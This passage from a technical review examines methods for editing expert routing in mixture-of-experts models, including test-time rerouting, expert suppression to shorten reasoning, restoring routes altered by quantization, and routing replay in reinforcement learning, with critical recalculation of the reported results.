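If a model correctly answers a question about where objects are in a picture, its routing for that question may also suit another question of the same kind. *R2-T2* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) tests this idea on MoAI-7B and MoVA-7B, two models that answer questions about images. MoAI has six experts and MoVA has seven, each extracting a different kind of visual or language information. Each model uses a single vector of expert weights, $r$, for the whole input, so editing $r$ affects all of it.

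R2-T2 starts from a reference set of questions that the model answered correctly, taken from nine datasets. A separate model turns each question into a vector, and R2-T2 finds the five reference questions whose vectors lie closest to that of the new question. It then adjusts $r$ in one of three ways:

- Kernel regression moves $r$ towards the average of the neighbours' own weights, counting closer neighbours more.
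- Mode finding ignores what the questions are about and moves $r$ towards the nearest dense cluster of successful weight vectors.
- Neighbourhood gradient descent makes the model answer the neighbours with the new question's weights, and changes $r$ to lower the loss on their known answers.

The third rule minimises

$$L(r) = \frac{\sum_i K(x_i, x)\, \ell\big(f(x_i, r), y_i\big)}{\sum_i K(x_i, x)}$$

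where $x$ is the new question, $x_i$ a neighbour with known answer $y_i$, $f(x_i, r)$ the model's output on that neighbour when it uses the weights $r$, and $\ell$ the loss. The kernel $K$ is larger for closer neighbours. The new question's answer doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

This rule worked best. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, it raised MoAI's accuracy from 79.3% to 85.2% and MoVA's from 74.3% to 81.2%. Oracle selection, which uses gradient descent on the correct answer, reached 92.1% and 87.6%. Li and colleagues report that their method achieved 70–80% of the possible improvement, but the share calculated from their scores is 35–61%, depending on the model and benchmark. On a benchmark of spatial questions, R2-T2 corrected 28.1% of MoAI's wrong answers and made 2.3% of its right answers wrong.

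R2-T2 took 67.5 trillion arithmetic operations per question instead of 9.9 trillion, because every gradient step runs the model on five neighbours. Li and colleagues did not compare R2-T2 with random edits, or with another way of using nearly seven times as much computation.

### From one weight vector to routes in a language model

A language model has a route for every token at every layer, so there is far more to adjust. In OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeekMoE, *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) adjusts only the 20 experts with the highest weights in each of the last five layers, and only for the last token of the question. It uses the same three rules as R2-T2, with three neighbours.

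C3PO adjusts the experts' weights, which can also change which experts are selected. In the four-expert layer from earlier, a softmax over all four logits gives weights of 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03. Suppose the neighbours' average is 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. Moving a tenth of the way towards that average lowers expert 2 to 0.20 and raises expert 3 to 0.21, so expert 3 replaces expert 2. When Li and colleagues let every weight in OLMoE vary, the router's original eight experts made up only 71.3% of the final eight, so on average more than two of the eight changed.

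The table gives average accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Similar solved examples in the prompt | 73.7% | 69.5% |
| C3PO, kernel regression | 76.9% | 72.5% |
| C3PO, neighbourhood gradient descent | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Gradient descent on the correct answer | 85.2% | 80.8% |

Li and colleagues describe C3PO as reaching about 93% of the upper bound on accuracy, but the unedited OLMoE already reaches 82%. C3PO closed 61% of the gap between the unedited model's accuracy and the upper bound for OLMoE, and 56% for DeepSeekMoE.

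These scores date from early 2025 and come from models that were small even then, so they are now useful mainly as evidence about the method. Li and colleagues again ran no random edits and no equal-compute comparison. Their closest test to a control used a weaker model to find neighbours, which cut OLMoE's average from 79.2% to 71.3%, so the choice of examples seems to matter a good deal. However, they compared layers, token positions, neighbour counts and kernels on the same six benchmarks that supply the final scores, which probably inflates the OLMoE result. DeepSeekMoE was not used in those comparisons and still gained 8 points.

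The method did worse when another group tested it. In *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran C3PO on five benchmarks where the model writes out its answer. Average accuracy rose from 33.6% to 34.3% in OLMoE, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 41.8% to 39.8% in Qwen1.5-MoE. This wasn't a full replication, because they used the weaker kernel regression rule and only 100 reference examples per benchmark, where the original had thousands. An edit designed for the last token of a multiple-choice question may also have little effect on an answer hundreds of tokens long.

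### The text so far

Su and colleagues propose a method of their own that needs no solved examples. It adds a vector $\delta$ to the router logits at each MoE layer, with one number per expert:

$$\tilde{s} = W_r x + \delta$$

The same $\delta$ applies to every token, so this edits the whole text, and it can change both the selection and the gate weights. All the vectors start at zero. The model reads the prompt, and five gradient steps adjust them to lower the loss on the prompt's own tokens:

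$$-\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i, \delta)$$

The model then generates 128 tokens with the adjusted routers. The procedure repeats on the prompt plus the new text until the answer is complete.

Across the five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 50.9% to 53.6% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 33.6% to 36.1% in OLMoE and from 41.8% to 43.7% in Qwen1.5-MoE. The gains were larger on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, at 3.7, 5.5 and 6.7 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the models solved six, nine and eleven more, respectively.

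It is not obvious why this should correct errors. The model didn't write the prompt, so the prompt contains outside information, and experts that predict it well may suit the task it describes. But no route fixed in advance can lower the expected loss on text that the model samples with its standard routes, by the earlier argument from Gibbs' inequality. Adjusting the routers to text the model has already written may therefore mostly make the model more confident in that text, whether or not it is right.

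The results are compatible with this worry but don't settle it. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, adjusting the routers once, on the prompt, gave 52.6%, and repeating the adjustment during generation added another point. GPT-OSS-20B became more consistent on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. A majority vote over eight attempts was right on 83.3% of them, up from 76.7% (two more problems), while the share with at least one correct attempt fell from 90.0% to 86.7% (one fewer problem). On the 2024 problems, the majority vote also improved, and the share with at least one correct attempt stayed the same.

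### Which layers to adjust

Unlike R2-T2 and C3PO, this method has a random control, for the choice of layers. Su and colleagues scale each layer's learning rate by what they call its confidence, averaged over tokens:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the softmax probability of the $j$-th selected expert. They tested alternatives in DeepSeek-V2-Lite:

| Layers adjusted | Average accuracy |
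|---|---|
| None | 50.9% |
| Random | 49.8% |
| Lowest confidence | 49.4% |
| Last five | 50.7% |
| All | 50.7% |
| Weighted by confidence | 53.6% |

Only the last version beat the unedited model on average. This is good evidence that not just any adjustment of this kind would help, but it also makes the method look fragile.

The explanation in terms of confidence is less convincing. In the four-expert layer, the selected experts have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.21, so $C$ is 1.06. A router that gave all four experts an equal probability of 0.25 would score higher, at 1.39, so a high $C$ doesn't reliably indicate a confident router. The confidence weights also sum to 1 over the model's 26 MoE layers, which cuts the average layer's learning rate to about 1/26 of the full rate. If the other versions ran at the full rate, part of the advantage could come from smaller steps.

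### Rerouting or voting

The extra gradient steps cost time. On HumanEval, the method used 1.96 trillion operations per problem instead of 0.47 trillion, and took 20 seconds instead of 11. Generating three answers without any edit used 1.68 trillion, which makes a majority vote over three answers a rough equal-compute comparison. Su and colleagues report the scores for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though they present voting as something to combine with their method more than as a rival:

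| | Unedited | Rerouted | Vote of three | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.1% | 73.6% | 75.3% | 77.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 22.6% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.9% | 54.2% |

Voting did better than rerouting on two of the three and needed slightly less computation. On HumanEval, rerouting scored 54.3%, while three unedited attempts scored 51.0% even with a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. By the same generous count, three attempts scored 70.0% on the other programming benchmark, compared with 62.7% for rerouting. Combining rerouting with voting did better than voting alone, but it used more computation than either method, and voting over more answers might have gained as much.

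### Experts that run when the model is reasoning

Another approach is to find out in advance what each expert seems to be for. RICE, from *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025), reinforces a few experts that tend to run on thinking markers, tokens that accompany explicit reasoning. According to Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, it finds them with normalised pointwise mutual information, which for an expert $e$ and a marker $m$ is

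$$\text{nPMI}(e, m) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(e, m)}{p(e)\,p(m)}}{-\log p(e, m)}$$

The score is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither ever occurs without the other. Suppose markers make up 1% of tokens, and an expert runs on 6% of all tokens but on half of the markers. They then occur together on 0.5% of tokens, while chance predicts 0.06%, so the score is 0.40. The score can't distinguish an expert that does something useful for reasoning from one that just processes those particular words.

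Wang and colleagues reduce the dependence on particular words by labelling what the model is doing. They split written reasoning into sentences and clauses, and had GPT-5.5 assign each to one of six behaviours: planning, execution (working out a new result), restatement, recalling a fact, reflection (checking or revising earlier work) or conclusion. At each layer, they then scored every expert by how much more often the router selects it during a behaviour $b$ than in general:

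$$a_{b,e} = p(e \text{ selected} \mid b) - p(e \text{ selected})$$

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these associations carried over between subjects. Wang and colleagues selected the ten experts at one layer that scored highest for a behaviour in one dataset, then used them to detect the same behaviour in another. The AUROC was 0.77, and about 0.72 when they ignored the first five tokens of each segment, so opening phrases like "Let me check" explain little of the result.

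Wang and colleagues edit a run by overwriting the router scores of chosen layer-expert pairs to switch them off or force them in. Much like the logit edits described earlier, this changes both the selection and the gate weights. The technique comes from earlier work on steering models towards safety and faithfulness. The edit applies to every token the model generates. They chose the behaviour, the direction and the number of pairs using development problems separate from the test.

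### Shorter reasoning, not better reasoning

The edits that performed best on the development problems all suppressed planning experts, and some also suppressed other experts. Across four models and four benchmarks, they cut the number of generated tokens by a median of 30.4%. Accuracy held steady or rose in 14 of the 16 settings and fell by at most 0.5 points in the other two. Suppressing random sets of experts of the same size lengthened the output in 14 settings and often hurt accuracy. A prompt asking for concise reasoning saved fewer tokens than the edits did in every setting.

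Wang and colleagues state clearly that this reduces the compute needed for reasoning but does not improve it. Boosting the experts associated with a behaviour did not reliably raise accuracy. Three of the models gained 2.1 to 3.3 points on the 2026 AIME problems, but with 30 problems and eight attempts at each, that is only about five to eight more correct attempts out of 240.

In a further experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B typically reached its first answer 8% of the way through its reasoning and spent the rest checking it. Suppressing planning experts only after that first answer raised accuracy from 84% to 97% on 100 problems from MATH500. In the main test, suppression raised the model's MATH500 accuracy by only 0.4 points. The larger gain may come from runs that would otherwise have hit the 16,384-token limit before giving a final answer. If so, the edit let the model give answers it had already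 found, which is useful but doesn't correct faulty reasoning.

The effect also lasted only as long as the edit. Wang and colleagues restarted the model at 314 points after its first answer, just before a new stage of reasoning. The unedited model ended its reasoning within about 170 tokens 5% of the time. Suppressing planning experts throughout raised this to 17%, but suppressing them only during the preceding stage gave 6%. In one run, the model returned to a check it had put off as soon as the suppression stopped. A single brief edit meant to fix a long solution would probably have the same problem.

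### An association doesn't predict the effect of an edit

Someone who wanted less rechecking would naturally suppress the experts associated with reflection. Wang and colleagues tried this and other behaviours on 100 MATH500 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Experts suppressed | Change in generated tokens |
|---|---|
| Planning | −22% |
| Reflection | +5% |
| Restatement | +1% |
| Execution | +52% |

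Suppressing execution experts more strongly cut accuracy to 40%. Only suppressing planning experts had the desired effect, which Wang and colleagues explained afterwards by noting that each new round of checking begins with a plan. They used the associations to shortlist experts, but needed trial edits on development problems to find out which ones to suppress.

*From Observation to Intervention* tests the same kind of inference more directly. It audits four statistics that engineers use to choose which experts to delete when shrinking a model: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average gate weight when selected, and the average size and spread of its activations. If these statistics measure importance, removing the highest-scoring expert at a token should raise the loss more than removing the lowest-scoring one. The audit compares the two removals at 200 tokens for each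 statistic, at five layers in each of three models (OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for a total of 60 tests.

None of the 60 passed the audit, which required passing both a corrected $t$-test and a rank-based test. The largest effect, for the spread of activations at Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, passed only the $t$-test. Its Cohen's $d$ was 0.22, meaning that the average difference in loss was 0.22 of its standard deviation.

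As a check on sensitivity, the audit also ranked experts by their gate weight at the token itself. This produced the one positive result already described, a $d$ of 0.23 at OLMoE's last layer. The contrast between the two rankings is weaker than the audit suggests. Their effects are almost the same size, and the positive one has a rank-test $p$-value of 0.019, which also misses its corrected threshold of 0.01. The intervals are about ±0.14 around each estimate, so the audit could easily have missed small real effects.

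Removing an expert with a larger gate weight does tend to change the residual stream more. Across Qwen1.5-MoE's experts, the rank correlation between gate weight and the size of this change was 0.56 to 0.74 at the five layers tested. An expert can therefore contribute a lot to the residual stream yet have little effect on the next token, because the rest of the network compensates for its removal or never uses its contribution.

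The audit is a good reason not to pick experts for an edit from usage statistics alone, but it doesn't test the scores behind RICE or *Routes of Reasoning*. It removes one expert at one token of ordinary text, whereas Wang and colleagues suppress up to 200 layer-expert pairs throughout a solution. Their comparison with random sets is direct evidence that their choice of experts mattered.

### Sampling where the router is unsure

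The last signal is the router's uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found that router scores drop steeply over the first few experts and then level off. Their method, Expert-Sample, therefore keeps the first few experts fixed and varies only the rest, which it treats as nearly interchangeable.

At each MoE layer, Expert-Sample always keeps the top $k_{\text{keep}}$ experts. It fills the remaining $k - k_{\text{keep}}$ places at random from the experts ranked from $k_{\text{keep}} + 1$ to a limit $r$, using the Gumbel noise described earlier. A temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the draw favours higher-ranked experts. The selected experts keep their original weights, rescaled to sum to 1, so the noise affects which experts are chosen but not their relative weights.

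In the four-expert layer, with $k = 2$ and $k_{\text{keep}} = 1$, expert 1 always runs. If the temperature divides the logits, then at $\tau = 1$ the second expert is expert 2 in 49% of draws, expert 3 in 44% and expert 4 in 7%. Raising $\tau$ to 2 changes these shares to 43%, 41% and 16%. In a model that selects eight experts, keeping the top four and drawing the other four from ranks 5 to 32 would allow 20,475 routes per token and layer.

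Yoon and colleagues used the correct token to rank their sampled routes. Expert-Sample doesn't have that token, so the model writes several complete solutions with different random routes, and a majority vote or a separate checker then chooses among them. The aim is to vary the solutions at an ordinary sampling temperature, because raising the temperature on the output tokens also adds variety but makes the text less stable.

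Each attempt runs the usual number of experts, so it uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary attempt. The fair baseline is therefore an equal number of ordinary attempts at their best output temperature. Counting how often at least one attempt is right would not be enough, because more varied attempts can raise that figure without making it easier to tell which one is right.

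## Restoring routes changed by numerical error

With most rerouting methods, experimenters have to guess which route would have been better. But when rounding errors change a route, they can run the same model without the rounding to see which experts it would have selected. That original route may not be the best one available, but restoring it should undo any harm the change caused.

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest of a few allowed values. This saves memory but makes most of them slightly wrong. The key-value cache holds the vectors that attention computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, so it is an obvious candidate for quantization.

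Gu simulates a 4-bit cache. For each token and attention head, the rounding step is one-seventh of the largest absolute value in the vector. If the largest value is 3.5, the step is 0.5, so 1.3 becomes 1.5 and 0.2 becomes 0. The router keeps its 16-bit weights and arithmetic, so errors reach it only through the hidden state, after attention has read the rounded cache.

The main experiment uses OLMoE-1B-7B and 96 passages from Wikipedia and the web. The model reads 64 tokens of each passage, and Gu then measures its loss on the next 192. The text is fixed, so every run predicts the same tokens.

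### Four runs

Gu crosses clean and quantized computation with clean and quantized routes. Pinning one run's routes and gate weights in the other supplies the two mixed cases. The table gives the loss in each case, in nats per token above the fully clean run. (The 0.0582 is calculated from the other figures that Gu reports.)

| | Clean routes | Quantized routes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean computation | 0 | 0.0092 |
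| Quantized computation | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

Someone who uses the quantized model gets the bottom-right case. Restoring the clean routes moves it to the bottom left. Write $L_{qc}$ for the loss with quantized computation and clean routes, and likewise for the other cases. The route-mediated fraction is the share of the total damage that this move removes:

$$\text{RMF} = \frac{\sum (L_{qq} - L_{qc})}{\sum (L_{qq} - L_{cc})}$$

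Gu adds up both differences over all passages before dividing, because a passage with almost no damage would otherwise produce a wild ratio.

The figures in the table give (0.0757 − 0.0582)/0.0757, or 23%, which is low for this experiment. The main estimate is 31%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 41%, and five new runs of the program gave between 29% and 34%. The fraction was 43% (33% to 52%) on text that Gu had set aside for a final test, and 29% in Qwen1.5-MoE. "About a third" seems a fair summary, but the second digit of these percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

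Changed routes cost 0.0175 nats when the rest of the computation is quantized, but only 0.0092 when it is clean. The difference is the interaction term:

$$I = (L_{qq} - L_{qc}) - (L_{cq} - L_{cc}) = 0.0083$$

Its interval excludes zero, so some of the damage occurs only when routing and computation are both disturbed. The route-mediated fraction attributes all of this shared damage to routing, which is the right choice for predicting how much a repair could recover. If the effect of routing were measured in the clean model instead, it would account for only 12% of the damage in the table.

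### The share depends on what was rounded

In *EAC-MoE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) had already run the same four cases with 3-bit weights instead of a 4-bit cache. For Mixtral-8x7B, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 3.84 in the clean model, 4.17 with only the routes changed, 4.21 with only the weights quantized, and 4.65 with both. Applied to log perplexity, Gu's formula gives a route-mediated fraction of 52% for Mixtral-8x7B and 53% for DeepSeekMoE. The interaction is again positive in both models, at 9% and 14% of the damage respectively.

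Restoring the original routes helps much less when the same Mixtral model is rounded more severely. In *GEMQ*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed its experts to an average of 1.5 bits per weight, which sent over 40% of tokens to different experts and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 3.84 to 9.66. Inserting the router logits recorded from the original model lowered perplexity only to 9.29, removing about 4% of the added loss (log perplexity). Retraining the routers to suit the compressed experts lowered it to 7.69, removing 25% of the added loss. The retraining used Wikipedia text, but the gain on a separate web corpus was just as large. The original route is a good target only while the experts still compute roughly what they did when the router was trained.

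Felicio counted changes in the model's most likely next token instead of measuring loss. Restoring all router logits in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B removed 7–15% of these changes at 4 bits and 48–66% at 8 bits. At 8 bits there is little other damage, but router margins are thin enough for even small errors to change routes. Some of the 8-bit share may also come from exact ties between router logits. In Gu's simulation, the share instead rises at first as damage grows, from 31% to 58% over about a fivefold increase, then falls to 54% at about twelve times the original damage. So no single figure describes how much of quantization's harm passes through routing.

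Deleting cache entries, a harsher way to save memory, changes routes too. *MoEZip* (Kim and Baek, 2026) found that as more of the cache was deleted, the model changed experts more often and its answers got worse. Kim and Baek think the changed routes are probably the main cause. But deletion also removes information that the answers need, and separating the two effects requires an intervention like Gu's, because the correlation can't.

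### Detecting a changed route and predicting its effect

Ideally, a repair tool would restore only the routes whose change did harm. Gu measures the quantized model's loss on each token twice, once with the model choosing its own routes and once with every route fixed to the one used in the clean run. If the loss is higher when the model chooses its own routes, Gu labels the changed routes harmful at that token.

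The router margin at the last layer detected quite well whether that layer's route had changed (AUROC 0.772). Among tokens whose route did change, the margin was no better than guessing at separating harmful changes from helpful ones (AUROC 0.490). About 57% of the changes were harmful.

When the router scores two experts almost equally, a swap is likely, but whether the swap helps depends on what the two experts compute and on which token actually comes next. Close scores also give little reason to expect the router's original choice to be better.

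Gu then tried 80 router statistics per token, including margins and entropies, from all 16 layers. A logistic classifier reached 0.512 and a more flexible one 0.508. With 2,553 changed tokens, the intervals go no higher than 0.546, so these features contain at most a weak signal. A combination of router statistics did no better in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, at 0.507. None of these tests used the full hidden state, and Gu doesn't claim that a predictor with access to it would fail.

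Watching the last layer also misses tokens whose routes changed only at earlier layers. Tokens whose route changed at the last layer account for only 45% of the net routing damage, and nearly all the rest falls on these missed tokens. Among tokens with no change at the last layer, 55% had a harmful label.

### Do the harmful and helpful changes cancel?

Gu reports that harmful and helpful changes nearly cancel, at +0.043 and −0.047 nats. If these were the two parts of the routing damage, they would sum to slightly below zero, which contradicts the positive 0.0175 from the four runs.

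The paper's appendix shows that the two figures come from a different experiment, though the main text is easy to misread on this point. In that experiment, Gu smoothed the layer's behaviour near ties so that swapping two experts caused less of a jump. Smoothing recovered 0.043 nats on tokens with harmful changes and lost 0.047 on tokens with helpful ones. The overall gain was about 0.0025 nats, which is what those two averages would give if 55% of the tokens were in the harmful group. The near-zero figure is therefore the net benefit of smoothing, which dampens both helpful and harmful changes, and the changes themselves still do harm on balance.

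For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Gu splits the routing damage into a harmful component of 0.204 nats and a helpful one of −0.182. The helpful component cancels nearly 90% of the harm, leaving net damage of 0.022 nats. A perfect selective repair would look very attractive on these numbers, since it could remove the whole 0.204 and keep the helpful changes.

### Selective repair barely works

Gu tested this by running the repairs rather than adding up the labels. An oracle policy pins the clean route at tokens that the labels mark as harmful, a random policy pins tokens at the same rate, and a margin policy chooses them by router margin. Only the last two could work in practice. The table gives the share of route-mediated damage that each recovered over 384 passages, with 95% intervals:

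| Policy | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 8.9% (6.4 to 11.4) | 8.4% (6.4 to 10.6) |
| Random | 8.4% (5.7 to 11.1) | 6.1% (4.1 to 8.1) |
| Margin | 3.6% (1.4 to 5.9) | 4.3% (2.8 to 5.7) |

Knowing every label had no detectable benefit in OLMoE, but in DeepSeek it gave a gain of 2.3 percentage points over random selection (0.9 to 3.7). The margin policy did worse than random selection in both models, and it isn't clear why.

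The oracle's failure looks paradoxical, because its labels are correct. But they describe what happens when every route is pinned, and the oracle pins only some of them. Suppose a text has two tokens, A and then B, with these losses:

| Tokens pinned | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| B only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| A only | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

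A comparison of the first two rows shows that pinning hurts A and helps B, so the oracle pins only B. This gains nothing, because B improved only when restoring A's route gave attention better input. Pinning A alone would have produced the full benefit, even though A was labeled as hurt by pinning.

Gu anticipates the problem and warns that a token's label is "not a composable individual treatment effect". The oracle in this test therefore isn't an upper limit on selective repair. A policy that chose tokens for their effect on the whole remaining text might do better, but finding those tokens would take many more runs. A better predictor of the labels wouldn't have made selective repair work in OLMoE, where even perfect labels didn't help. Gu could not confirm on the set-aside text that the oracle's recovery was negligible, because the upper end of the interval was 0.0082, just over the preset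 limit of 0.008.

### Pinning every route

Restoring all the routes works far better, though Gu's percentages for it use different denominators and are easy to misread:

| Routes pinned | Share of what | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Total quantization damage | 27% | | 41% |
| Those of the prefix | Route-mediated damage | 23% | 46% | 2% (not significant) |
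| Those the oracle selects | Route-mediated damage | 8.9% | 8.4% | |

The prefix is the text that the model reads before it starts to generate. By definition, pinning every route recovers all of the route-mediated damage. If that is 31% of the total in OLMoE, pinning the prefix recovers about 7% of the total and the oracle about 3%. (The conversion for the oracle assumes that its percentages are shares of the net route-mediated damage, as Gu's caption has it. A column heading calls them fractions of the harmful part.)

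Pinning every route requires a complete clean run, and anyone who has one doesn't need the quantized run. Pinning only the prefix is more realistic, because a system could process the prompt at full precision once and store its routes. The stored routes take about 22 bytes per token per layer, while keeping the prefix's cache at 8 bits instead of 4 adds about 2,048 bytes. In Gu's comparison, the stored routes reversed 29% of the route-mediated damage and the 8-bit cache reversed 95%, so the routes reversed much more damage per byte but less overall.

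Unlike the other two models, Qwen3 rescales its gate weights to sum to 1, and this at first seemed to explain its poor prefix result. Gu tested that explanation by turning rescaling on in OLMoE and off in Qwen3. Pinning every route recovered a good part of the damage with or without rescaling, so rescaling doesn't determine whether pinning works. However, routing damage was 7 to 10 times as large without rescaling.

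### A real 4-bit cache does less damage

All these results come from simulated rounding. Gu also ran OLMoE with a cache actually stored in 4 bits, and the route-mediated fraction was 19%, with an interval from −11% to 39%. This interval is consistent with both the simulation and no routing damage. The test had little power because the real cache raised the loss by only 0.0082 nats, about a ninth of the simulated damage. At 3 and 2 bits the fraction fell to 13% and 9%, while the simulation had predicted a rise, so the peak of 58% may well not occur in practice.

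Even a perfect repair would also have corrected few wrong answers, because the simulated cache raised the loss on 500 multiple-choice science questions but produced no clear drop in accuracy. Gu calls the study a pilot, and most of its results come from 96 to 384 passages and one kind of rounding. It is still the most direct test so far of whether router statistics can identify where a repair tool should act, and the statistics it tested could not.

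### Replaying routes during reinforcement learning

Knowing the route has proved more useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates solutions, a checker scores them, and an update makes the tokens of good solutions more likely. Large systems often generate the solutions with one program and compute the update with another. The two programs round differently, so the same token can take different routes in each, and the update then adjusts experts that weren't used to generate it.

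*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared routing in the training and inference programs on solutions to 2,048 mathematics problems. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of routing decisions differed between the two programs, and 94% of tokens had a different route in at least one layer. The paper's remedy, rollout routing replay, records the experts selected during inference and forces the training program to use them. It recomputes the gate weights from the training program's own logits so that the router can still learn.

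Replay halved the divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a similar model without experts. In one comparison, training collapsed after 60 steps without replay but ran for all 180 with it, and the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 71.8%. Replay reduced speed by about 3%.

Restoring routes is much easier than correcting errors because the aim is consistency. The recorded route is the right one because it produced the text, even if a different route would have produced better text. Replay also pins every token, so there is no need to decide which ones to pin.

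How much replay helps depends on the rest of the training system. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important MoE-specific change for stabilizing training. But in a test of the training system *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% without changing the reward curve. The reference run for GLM-5.2 in *Miles v0.1* (2026) has replay turned off.

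Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, point out that if the model has changed since it wrote a solution, its current router may choose an expert that the recorded route leaves out, and replay then prevents that expert from learning from the token. They compared replay with truncated importance sampling, which leaves the routes alone and reweights each token by how far its probability differs between the two programs. With one update per batch of solutions, the best score on the 2024 AIME was 74.9% with replay, 77.7% with no correction and 80.0% with reweighting. With sixteen updates per batch, replay beat no correction, by 61.0% to 53.4%, but reweighting reached 70.6%. Ma and colleagues had found replay better than reweighting, using different starting models and software, so it is still unclear which method is better.

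## Models with editable internal codes

An experimenter can restore a recorded route without knowing what it means, but correcting a model's own mistakes would be easier if the model expressed its internal choices in readable symbols, because someone could then see which symbol was wrong and replace it. Several groups have trained models with this aim. However, replacing a symbol corrects an error only if the rest of the network uses that symbol.

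### Codes for the states of a machine

The codebook lookups that Tamkin and colleagues added to trained transformers compare only the directions of vectors, so nothing stops the codes from growing longer during training. To keep them in check, they added a second term to the usual next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \text{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(a), \text{sg}(a)\big)$$

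Here $a$ is the vector entering a lookup, $\mathcal{C}(a)$ is the code or sum of codes that replaces it, and MSE is their mean squared difference. Because of the stop-gradient, sg, this term moves the codes towards the vectors without moving the vectors. Fitting codes to a frozen model worked much worse, so the rest of the network has to adapt to the lookups.

To check what the codes meant, they needed data with known hidden states, so they invented a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, that moves at each step to one of ten successors with equal probability. A small transformer received only the digits and predicted the next one. For example, the states 18, 00, 39 became 1 8 0 0 3 9. In the version they studied, each lookup returned one code from a codebook of 10,000.

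Some codes in the last three feed-forward layers occurred almost exclusively in one state. These codes detected their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Tamkin and colleagues then replaced the codes for the current state with those for another state. Averaged over 500 random transitions, the model's predictions moved most of the way to those it normally makes in the other state. The match was almost exact when they used codes that represent both a state and the digit after it. Changing the codes at only one feed-forward layer had a much smaller effect, so a correction has to replace several codes that represent the same state.

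This is strong evidence, because a generic disturbance would be unlikely to produce the successors of one particular state. But the lookups reduced the share of generated transitions that were valid, from 96.8% without them to 63.7% with readable single codes. Summing 128 codes at every lookup raised the share to 95.8%, but each code then contributes only a small part of the lookup's output.

### Steering by topic

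Tamkin and colleagues also looked for topic codes in two language models. They took codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some text, and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. Each lookup in these models outputs eight codes. The edit replaced either one of the eight or all eight with the topic code, at every token of the prompt and the continuation. The table shows the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic, for a model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia:

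| Topic | No edit | One code per lookup | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The edited texts often reached the topic only after many words, at a point where it fitted. Athmaram and colleagues' religion path, by contrast, had hardly changed the text of an ordinary MoE model. Here too, the lookups made the model worse, raising its loss from 2.41 to 2.74 nats, about that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The experiment also didn't involve correcting errors, since a text about football is no more correct than one about songs.

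### Small changes disappear at a lookup

A gentler edit would add a small vector just before the lookup instead of replacing the code. This usually does nothing. In vector-quantized autoencoders, which compress an input into codes and reconstruct it from them, the lookup normally picks the code at the smallest distance. Let $c$ be the closest code to a vector $h$, and $c'$ any other code. Expanding the squared distances shows that adding $\delta$ to $h$ leaves $c$ closer than $c'$ as long as

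$$\delta \cdot (c' - c) < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|h - c'\|^2 - \|h - c\|^2\right)$$

If $h = (0.9, 0.2)$ and the codes are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the right-hand side is $(0.65 - 0.05)/2 = 0.30$. Adding $(0, 0.25)$ to $h$ leaves the output at exactly $(1, 0)$, so nothing computed from the output changes. Adding $(0, 0.35)$ switches the output to $(1, 1)$.

If a small edit to a vector has no effect, that isn't evidence that the code is unimportant, because the lookup may still select the same code. Testing the code requires replacing its index or changing the vector enough that the lookup selects a different one. The lookup removes small changes completely only when it is the sole path to later layers. In Tamkin and colleagues' models, the residual stream bypasses every lookup, so a small change to the stream can still reach later layers.

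### Dynamic Latent Routing

Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, keep the hidden state and add a vector to it. They divide the text into chunks of four tokens and assign one of 32 codes to each chunk. At one chosen layer, a routing head (a single matrix $W$) scores the codes from the hidden state of the chunk's first token. The model then adds the chosen code's vector $e_a$, multiplied by a fixed strength $\alpha$, to every token in the chunk:

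$$z = W h_{\text{first}}, \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, e_a$$

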